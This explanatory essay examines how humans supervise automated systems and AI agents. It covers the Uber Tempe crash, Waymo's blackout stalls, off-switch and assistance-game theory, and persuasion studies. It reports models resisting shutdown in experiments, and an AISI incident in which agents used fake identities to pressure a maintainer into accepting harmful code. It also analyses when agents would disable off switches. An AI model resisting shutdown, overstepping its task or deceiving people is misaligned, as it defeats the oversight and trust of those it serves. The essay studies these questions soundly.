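One result favours the lone-pilot plan. Crews in the A320 simulator handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest period as in normal operation. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

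Both sides have commercial interests. The pilots' federation IFALPA argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety, and its members' jobs are at stake. Manufacturers want to sell aircraft that need fewer pilots on long flights. Before the study came out, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030.

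The study supports having a second human, but not a human partner in general, because both of its arrangements include an autopilot and at least one pilot. It did not test whether an autopilot does better with one person than with none. It does show how much a replacement for the second person would have to do, and most AI agents have no second person.

### The last safeguard in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator spent 34% of the time that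 the car was moving looking down towards it.

| Seconds before impact | Self-driving system, after NTSB | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back emergency braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
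| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system relied on the operator to handle a real emergency but did not alert the operator to it. If a crash was unavoidable after the delay, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

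An earlier alert, 1.2 seconds before impact, would only have given the operator time to slow down or swerve, because the car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph. Preventing the crash by braking required an operator who was already watching the road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

The operator was the last safeguard because Uber had removed the others. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have prevented the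 collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for failing to assess the risks, supervise its operators or guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Uber could have discovered the problem from the camera facing the operator in each car, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018, so the company knew distraction was a problem and was still running cars that had no protection against it.

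After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It left Volvo's braking switched on, and it changed its own system to brake even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.

### When the machine does not need an answer

US fighter aircraft have a safeguard in which the machine backs up the pilot. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, when blood drains from the brain, or become disoriented and fly into the ground without realising it. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system that takes control in these situations.

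The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It acts only when the aircraft is about to lose its last chance of clearing the ground, then flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled it out while the instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

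The fighter system's trigger does not depend on whether the pilot is conscious, which avoids the detection problem that Rutten and colleagues could not solve. An alert pilot who is diving on purpose would normally pull up before the system acts, so it rarely interferes. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms, but they dealt with them by delaying braking until it was too late to avoid the crash. The fighter system also waits, but it acts while there is still time to recover.

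The fighter system's decision is unusually easy because hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground and climbing is almost always safer. A coding agent whose user is asleep has no similar rule for deciding whether the user wanted an old folder deleted. The fighter system also only gives the pilot time to wake up, and a pilot who never does still cannot land.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

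Waymo's driverless taxis can request advice from remote staff, who do not steer the cars. The cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a person before crossing and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars managed without much trouble. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that at about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Cars waiting for a reply stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

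The cars got through most of the junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 successful crossings that day. But between noon and 11 p.m., the fleet also had 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car was recorded as unable to proceed without help. In more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the others. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

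The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This figure seems to count stops rather than cars, because only 829 Waymo vehicles entered the affected area during those hours. SFCTA also reports that at least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

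The blackout overloaded both the people who advised Waymo's cars and the people on its hotline for first responders, who could have had the cars moved. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Each car followed a cautious rule that had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule failed because hundreds of cars followed it at once, and because waiting in a junction is more harmful than it seems when you consider only one car. This could have happened without any remote worker making a mistake.

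Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars ask humans for help. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that have lost power, according to product manager Chinmay Jain, quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also added an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests.

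The company presumably asked for confirmations because it thought they prevented some bad crossings. It has not published how often its staff told a car to stay put, so outsiders cannot judge how much safety it gave up. Staff could have done this almost never, in which case the confirmations only added a way to fail.

Critics wanted more than a software change. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an operational management failure and said Waymo should have stopped the service earlier. Stanford CIS points out that a power cut could also take down wireless networks, and then no number of remote staff could help. The staff would be unreachable rather than overloaded, and the blackout alert might not reach the cars either. KQED reports that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic again on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor then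 called for tighter state rules.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate the limit by comparing how long a machine can work without help with how long it takes to help it:

maximum number of agents = (working time between requests + time to answer) ÷ time to answer

If an agent works for 60 minutes between requests and each answer takes two minutes, one person can supervise at most 62 ÷ 2 = 31 agents. If something makes every agent ask after 20 minutes instead, the limit drops to 22 ÷ 2 = 11, and a supervisor who can ordinarily handle 20 agents can no longer keep up.

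Even below the limit, agents have to queue because requests arrive at irregular intervals. The table shows averages for one supervisor and 20 agents, each of which stops after making a request until it gets an answer. The averages come from the standard model in which working times and answering times vary randomly around their means.

| Average working time between requests | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average time until an answer is complete | Agents at a standstill |
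|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 62% | 4.5 minutes | 1.4 of 20 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 12 minutes | 5.7 of 20 |
| 20 minutes | almost 100% | 20 minutes | 10 of 20 |

When requests come three times as often, the average delay grows more than fourfold and half of the agents are idle, even though the supervisor is no slower than before. If all 20 agents ask at the same moment, the last one waits 40 minutes for an answer.

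Agents that run the same software in the same city tend to get stuck at the same time. Coding agents could too, for example if a service they all use goes down. A manager who looked only at an ordinary day, when the supervisor has more than a third of the shift free, might assign more agents as if they always asked for help independently.

The supervisor can clear the queue by answering faster. At 30 seconds per answer, the limit rises from 11 agents to 41 if each asks every 20 minutes. But a supervisor who cuts a two-minute check to 30 seconds may be approving requests without reading them. The agents then keep working without an effective check, and a company that measured only response times would see this as an improvement.

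Extra staff help if they start work before a backlog builds. Waymo says it can add remote assistants as demand rises, but city supervisors were sceptical, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In December, the service was suspended less than an hour after requests surged, so reserve staff would have had to start work within minutes.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were driving and shared the staff equally, each could get about 1.4 minutes of help per hour. According to Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is a fair conclusion about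 an average day, but the ratio is weak evidence about a day when hundreds of cars need help at once.

To estimate that, outsiders would need to know how often the cars request remote help and how long an answer takes. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues in its report that fully driverless cars need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a human backup behind the wheel. The office questioned seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla. None disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

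## Should an agent defer to a partner who may be wrong?

An agent that gets an answer from its human partner still has to decide whether to follow it. An agent that always obeys repeats every mistake the person makes, but nobody can correct one that obeys only when it agrees. Much of the theory on this choice uses mathematical models called assistance games.

In an assistance game, a person and an agent share the goal of getting the person what they want, but only the person knows what that is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that the person's behaviour is then evidence about what they value, and that the agent has to stay unsure of the goal. For example, a user who undoes an agent's edit reveals something about what they wanted. The framework's older name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because the agent works backwards from behaviour to the rewards behind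 it.

The alternative is to give the agent a fixed objective. Such an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off, and this is dangerous if the objective is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that only maximise expected reward, with a reward function that scores some catastrophes as slightly positive and shutdown as zero. In one of those catastrophes, the agent scores higher by carrying on than by shutting down.

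### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent in an assistance game would leave its off switch enabled. The agent is considering one action, whose value to the person, U, is positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. The agent knows only how likely each value of U is. It can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by those probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person decide.

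Without asking, the agent can get at most max(E[U], 0), the better of acting and switching off. Now suppose it asks someone who knows U and never errs. The person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0), and deferring is worth the average of that, E[max(U, 0)]. In every single case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

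E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, however confident it is. This result depends on the link between the person's decision and U. If something unrelated to U, such as lightning, decided whether the agent stopped, waiting would be worth a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two.

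People do err, and a small example shows how much error the argument can tolerate. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a perfect person is worth 6, because the person blocks all the bad cases. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and not acting is worth 0. If an agent is 60% sure that an action is good, acting is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a person who misjudges actions with probability e is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the agent is 90% sure, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so deferring is better only if the person is wrong less than 10% of the time.

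| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Value of deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time | Defer if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent certain of its action's value should defer to a person only if that person never errs. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model.

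### Does a more capable agent have less reason to defer?

The table's first column gives the probability that an action is good for this person, and estimating that takes more than technical skill. A stronger coding agent can predict more accurately what a command will do and still not know whether the user wanted to keep the old folder. So a more skilled agent should not necessarily listen less, although the table seems to imply that it should.

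If greater capability makes the agent justifiably more confident, then deferring to the same fallible person eventually lowers the expected result. But the loss can be small. In the bottom row of the table, deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time reduces an expected result of 9.8 by 0.4.

The stakes matter as much as the confidence. If a good action gains G, a bad one loses L, and the action is good with probability p, deferring is better when

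e < (1 − p)L ÷ (pG + (1 − p)L)

With p = 90% and equal stakes of 10, the limit is 10%. If the bad outcome loses 1,000 instead, the limit rises to about 92%, so the agent should defer even to someone who is usually wrong. Unequal stakes can also favor acting without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. The user would gain 45 on average if the assistant is right and lose only 5 if it is wrong. If the user's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

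The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to err on good and bad actions. If they catch a share c of the bad ones and wrongly stop a share f of the good ones, deferring is better when (1 − p)Lc is greater than pGf. This is the reviewer's break-even condition with stakes added. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a wrongful-refusal rate of 3% and one dangerous command in 1,000, deferring is better if the harm from a dangerous command is more than about 220 times the benefit of a harmless one.

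Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

advantage of deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of being overruled

Responsiveness is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it at random. Greater uncertainty therefore favours deferring only if the person's decisions follow the action's value. A user who sees one line of raw command can't be more careful with a dangerous command unless they recognise the danger, so approval prompts may work less well than the model predicts.

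Asking also has no downside in the model, which is rarely true in practice. At 90% confidence, asking even a person who is never wrong adds only 1 to the value of acting, so a delay that lowers the value by more than 1 outweighs the benefit. Designers cannot avoid this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that unwarranted uncertainty strengthens the agent's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

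### When guessing beats obeying

In the off-switch game, the person makes one decision. Over a longer period, an agent can learn from many orders, including mistaken ones. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate.

Suppose a user always prefers report format A but asks for B by mistake 30% of the time. An agent that obeys each order produces the right format 70% of the time. An agent that follows the majority of 11 orders gets it right about 92% of the time, because independent mistakes are unlikely to make up a majority.

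Milli and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best estimating robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better unless the person's orders are always optimal. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. When the person was more erratic, the robot took longer to learn but eventually gained more by disobeying.

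A wrong model can reverse the result. Suppose the user makes no mistakes and wants format A for colleagues and format B for clients, who receive 30% of the reports. An agent whose model leaves out the audience sees the same mixture of orders as before. It treats every request for B as a mistake and produces A instead, so it gets all the client reports wrong, while an obedient agent would get every report right.

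Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that simply followed orders. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few. Milli and colleagues also found that the theoretically best robot could act differently if it misjudged how error-prone the person was, while a robot using a simpler estimation method was unaffected by that mistake.

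They propose a trial period as a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one individually. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot stays obedient. This improved results when features were missing and did little harm when none were. But it would not catch the problem with the client reports, because an agent that knows nothing about audiences can still explain a single request for format B.

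Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

Uncertainty keeps an agent from resisting being switched off only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a single programming error. In its game, a safe option is worth 1, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which, but the agent knows that it should learn from the person.

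In 10% of cases, the agent's reward function has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so the agent scores the −50 outcome as +54. The agent is still unsure which situation it is in, but the risky option now looks better in both, so nothing the person says can change its choice. The error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which averages 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to follow it.

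If the programmers hard-code the agent to stop on command, the person can order the safe option and shut down any agent that takes the risky one. The average result is then 0.9. But this works only if the agent has to pass through a state where the command takes effect, and Carey shows that a faulty agent will avoid that state if it can. Programmers could give the agent equal rewards for shutting down and continuing, but then even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button would be enough to make the agent avoid it.

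Neth argues that the agent's starting beliefs about people cause a similar problem. The off-switch game appealed to researchers because it is hard to write down what people want, and an agent that always defers doesn't need a perfect description. But if a person's answers can be misleading, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, the beliefs it holds before it gets an answer. The right prior may be as hard to write down as the right goal.

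Neth also separates deferring from learning. An agent that defers is bound by the answer, while an agent that only wants information can listen and then act as it chooses. An agent can therefore have an incentive to ask questions without having one to accept correction. If there is a 2% chance that the hotel customer's answer is misleading, the assistant still does best by booking whatever the customer says.

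In Neth's more worrying example, an agent is confident about a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and carries it out without asking. High confidence alone would not lead to this. By the formula above, an agent that assigned even a 1% chance to a loss 1,000 times larger than the gain would defer to a person who was wrong 90% of the time. The agent would also have to underestimate how bad the loss would be, a kind of mistake that a strange prior could produce.

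Formal guarantees need strong conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to, provided that, among other conditions, the agent knows everything the person has observed and the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised themselves. If the agent can learn from another source what the person wants, it may do better to disable the off switch, gather that information and then decide.

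### When each partner knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may do better by not asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the agent.

In one example, an agent has code that will delete files. The code suits either an old or a new operating system. Only the agent knows which system the code suits, and only the user knows which one the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

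| Result of running the code, after Garber and colleagues | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code averages −1 on the old system, so the user refuses, and +2 on the new one, so the user agrees. The average result over all four combinations of code and system is then 1. The pair can raise this to 1.75 if the agent asks only about new-style code. It can run old-style code without asking because that code at worst fails harmlessly.

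If the agent could also tell the user which type of code it had, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best strategy in which it always defers. The case for asking permission is therefore weaker when the prompt leaves out what the agent knows.

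Giving the user more information can make the agent defer less. In another version of the game, letting the user see the full version number instead of only its first digit raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but under the best strategy the agent then asked less often. A slightly better communication channel can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues do not conclude that agents should act alone whenever doing so increases the payoff, since the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people care about.

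Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which asking fails because the person would not take the question seriously. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way and that its next grasp would topple the stack. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grasp is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so the operator would expect an average payoff of +49 and approve the grasp. The robot predicts this and, since asking would reduce the payoff, goes ahead without asking.

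If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question would serve as a warning and the operator would stop the grasp. Tong shows that repeated rounds can help the pair reach this understanding. This is another argument against requiring approval for every command, because an agent that always asks cannot use a question as a warning. Tong's robot can only act or ask, but a real robot that knew the bracket was failing could also stop.

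### Several principals who disagree

A refusal in the off-switch game means that the action is bad for the only person whose wishes count, but if an agent serves several people, one person's refusal means only that the action is bad for that person.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that serves several people who may want very different things and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Suppose a sales manager and a finance manager share an agent that can prepare only one report tonight. The sales report is worth 6 to the sales manager, the budget report is worth 8 to the finance manager, and neither values the other's report. The agent should prepare the budget report. But if the sales manager claims the sales report is worth 10, the agent prepares that one instead, and the total payoff falls from 8 to 6.

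Nobody here is malicious and the agent works as intended, but because it learns from people, they have a reason to mislead it. Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, suggests that a better rule won't remove the problem entirely. Roughly, any non-random rule for choosing among three or more options either lets one person dictate the outcome or sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting what they want.

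Fickinger and colleagues discourage people from misleading the agent by having them do some of the work first, while the agent learns from their choices. To mislead it, they would have to make choices they do not like. If lying lowers a person's reward by 1 in each round they work and raises it by 1 in each round the agent works, they benefit only if the agent works more than half of the rounds. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal their true preferences through their work if they get a large enough share of the rewards from their own actions.

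This solution becomes less useful as agents take over more of the work. Someone who hands over a whole task and checks the result in the morning has made few choices that meant giving something up, so the agent has little to learn from. The solution also doesn't settle whether adding up everyone's payoffs is fair. A company can avoid part of the problem by deciding in advance whose instructions take priority, but the agent then depends on one person again.

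### Why keep an off switch that lowers performance?

Most of these results compare expected payoffs as the agent calculates them. Supporters of correctability reply that the agent may be wrongly confident, and that it cannot discover this through calculations that take its confidence as given.

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that an action is right, the action gains 10 if right and loses 10 if wrong, and the person it can defer to errs 5% of the time. If the 99% is accurate, deferring lowers the expected payoff by 0.4. But if a design flaw makes the agent right only half the time when it reports 99%, acting is worth 0 on average and deferring is worth 4.5. That gain from deferring is more than ten times the loss in the first case, so deferring is the better policy if the chance of such a flaw is above about 8%.

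An agent that fully accounted for its possible flaws would reach the same answer, because an 8% chance of this flaw lowers its confidence from 99% to about 95%, which puts the person's 5% error rate just at the limit. But a flawed agent can't be relied on to make this adjustment, so the designers have to make it from outside by requiring the agent to defer even when its own estimate favours acting.

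Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that agents will resist shutdown as readily as some theorists expect. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's wishes should become more willing to stop when it receives one. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects an agent to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning has to explain why the agent would be so confused about human preferences, or so indifferent to them. Carey's example of a sign error offers one possible explanation, but it doesn't show how likely such an error is.

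Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from uncertainty about whether people wanted the task finished or the model stopped. That is reassuring about the models' aims, but a shutdown mechanism that depends on careful wording is poorly suited to emergencies.

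Making an agent correctable also reduces its performance, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. One training method teaches agents not to prefer longer runs over shorter ones, so they have no reason to prevent shutdown. In a simple game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, an ordinary agent presses it, but an agent trained this way presses it only about half the time. The more coins the extra time would bring, the greater the loss.

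A narrower rule may do less harm when the person is wrong. The agent must obey every order to stop, but not every order to act. If the person stops it by mistake, the usual result is lost work, although stopping is not always safe. Carey recommends putting this rule in a small, separate module that programmers can verify, so that it works even if the agent's goals and beliefs are wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to disable or avoid the module, and Carey leaves open how to ensure that.

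## What if the partner is deceived, malicious or misled by the AI?

The calculations about deference mostly treat a human partner's mistakes as accidents. But an outsider may have tricked the partner, the partner may want the harm, or the agent may have talked the partner into it. The partner's approval can then be worse than no check, because other people take it as a sign that the action is safe.

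These failures need different remedies. A more careful partner can resist deception. Care does nothing to stop a partner who intends the damage, but an agent that refuses some orders could limit that partner. Neither remedy helps much when the person and the agent share a false belief, because both see nothing to question.

### An agent that put pressure on a stranger

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. The agent created fake online identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

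AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The maintainer was a gatekeeper, not the agent's human partner. The closest the agent had to partners were the AISI staff who set the task, and they had no system for watching the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The maintainer was also in a better position than most partners, because a maintainer has no stake in the agent finishing its task, can read the proposed code, and has good reason to be wary of strangers.

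A person stopped an attack that the agent's own training had not prevented, which supports human review. But AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One refusal is also weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse, and an agent can approach many of them.

Outside experts drew different lessons in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blamed the people who gave the agents the task and the tools: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, was more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing methods nobody authorised. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

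The details partly support each of them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and errors in the set-up led some agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But in some runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agent believed it was dealing with real people.

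### How persuasive is an AI?

Unlike the maintainer, who had code to inspect, a partner often has little more than the agent's explanation, so it matters how persuasive an AI's explanations are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

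| Human persuaders, after Hackenburg and colleagues | How far they moved listeners | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

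The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for a conversation with an AI.

The AI's persuasive advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05).

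This complicates the advice that an agent should tell its partner everything it knows before asking permission. A longer explanation gives the partner more information to judge, but it can also be more persuasive, whether or not it is true. Limiting its length would reduce that effect but might leave out a fact the partner needs to decide well.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect on donations. This decline is more reassuring about elections than about approvals, because an approval only has to last until the command runs.

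The participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers, and none was supervising an agent. They could not run a test to settle the matter, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. A developer reviewing a familiar project might be much harder to persuade. An ordinary coding agent is also not instructed to persuade its user, although nobody had told AISI's agent to deceive anyone either.

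### When an intruder becomes the partner

In October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. According to the company's account in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attackers deceived two employees, one of them through an interview for a fake job. They later used a compromised computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take control of two other employees' systems. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

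An AI tool that works for an employee normally identifies that person by an account or a computer, so it cannot distinguish them from an intruder who has taken control of it. Requiring the employee to approve each action does not help if the intruder can also give that approval. A tool closely tied to one person therefore gives that person's access to anyone who can impersonate them.

Binance says it also stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If those were comparable to the one that succeeded, Binance blocked about 98% of the attempts and still suffered a very large theft. It has frozen about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds.

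### When the partner intends the harm

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during cruise. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest altitude it would accept. He kept the door locked while people outside knocked on it and struck it. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, and all 150 people on board died.

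The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French accident investigators, concludes that the co-pilot acted deliberately and had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms. "Malicious" may be the wrong word for someone so ill, but the important fact for the system's design is that the only person at the controls wanted to crash the plane.

The autopilot had no fault and flew the descent that the co-pilot had selected until impact. A terrain warning sounded for the last 25 seconds, but the warning system could not take control, unlike the collision avoidance system on the F-16. An AI agent that carries out whatever its partner approves would also carry out a malicious partner's plan, and a more capable agent would make the outcome worse.

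Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001, assuming that the threat came from outside. On this flight, the door kept out everyone who could have helped. BEA commented that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". Companies face a similar choice with AI agents. If an agent accepts orders from only one authorised user, outsiders will find it harder to misuse, but a colleague who needs to stop that user will also find it harder to intervene.

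The airline also relied on pilots to report that they were unfit to fly. The co-pilot's illness may have impaired the judgement needed to do so, and reporting it would have put the co-pilot's income and career at risk. Several doctors knew of the symptoms, but none informed the authorities. The co-pilot had flown on 35 days in the previous three months without any colleague reporting a concern. A system that must check whether its human partner is fit to be in charge therefore needs a source of information other than the partner.

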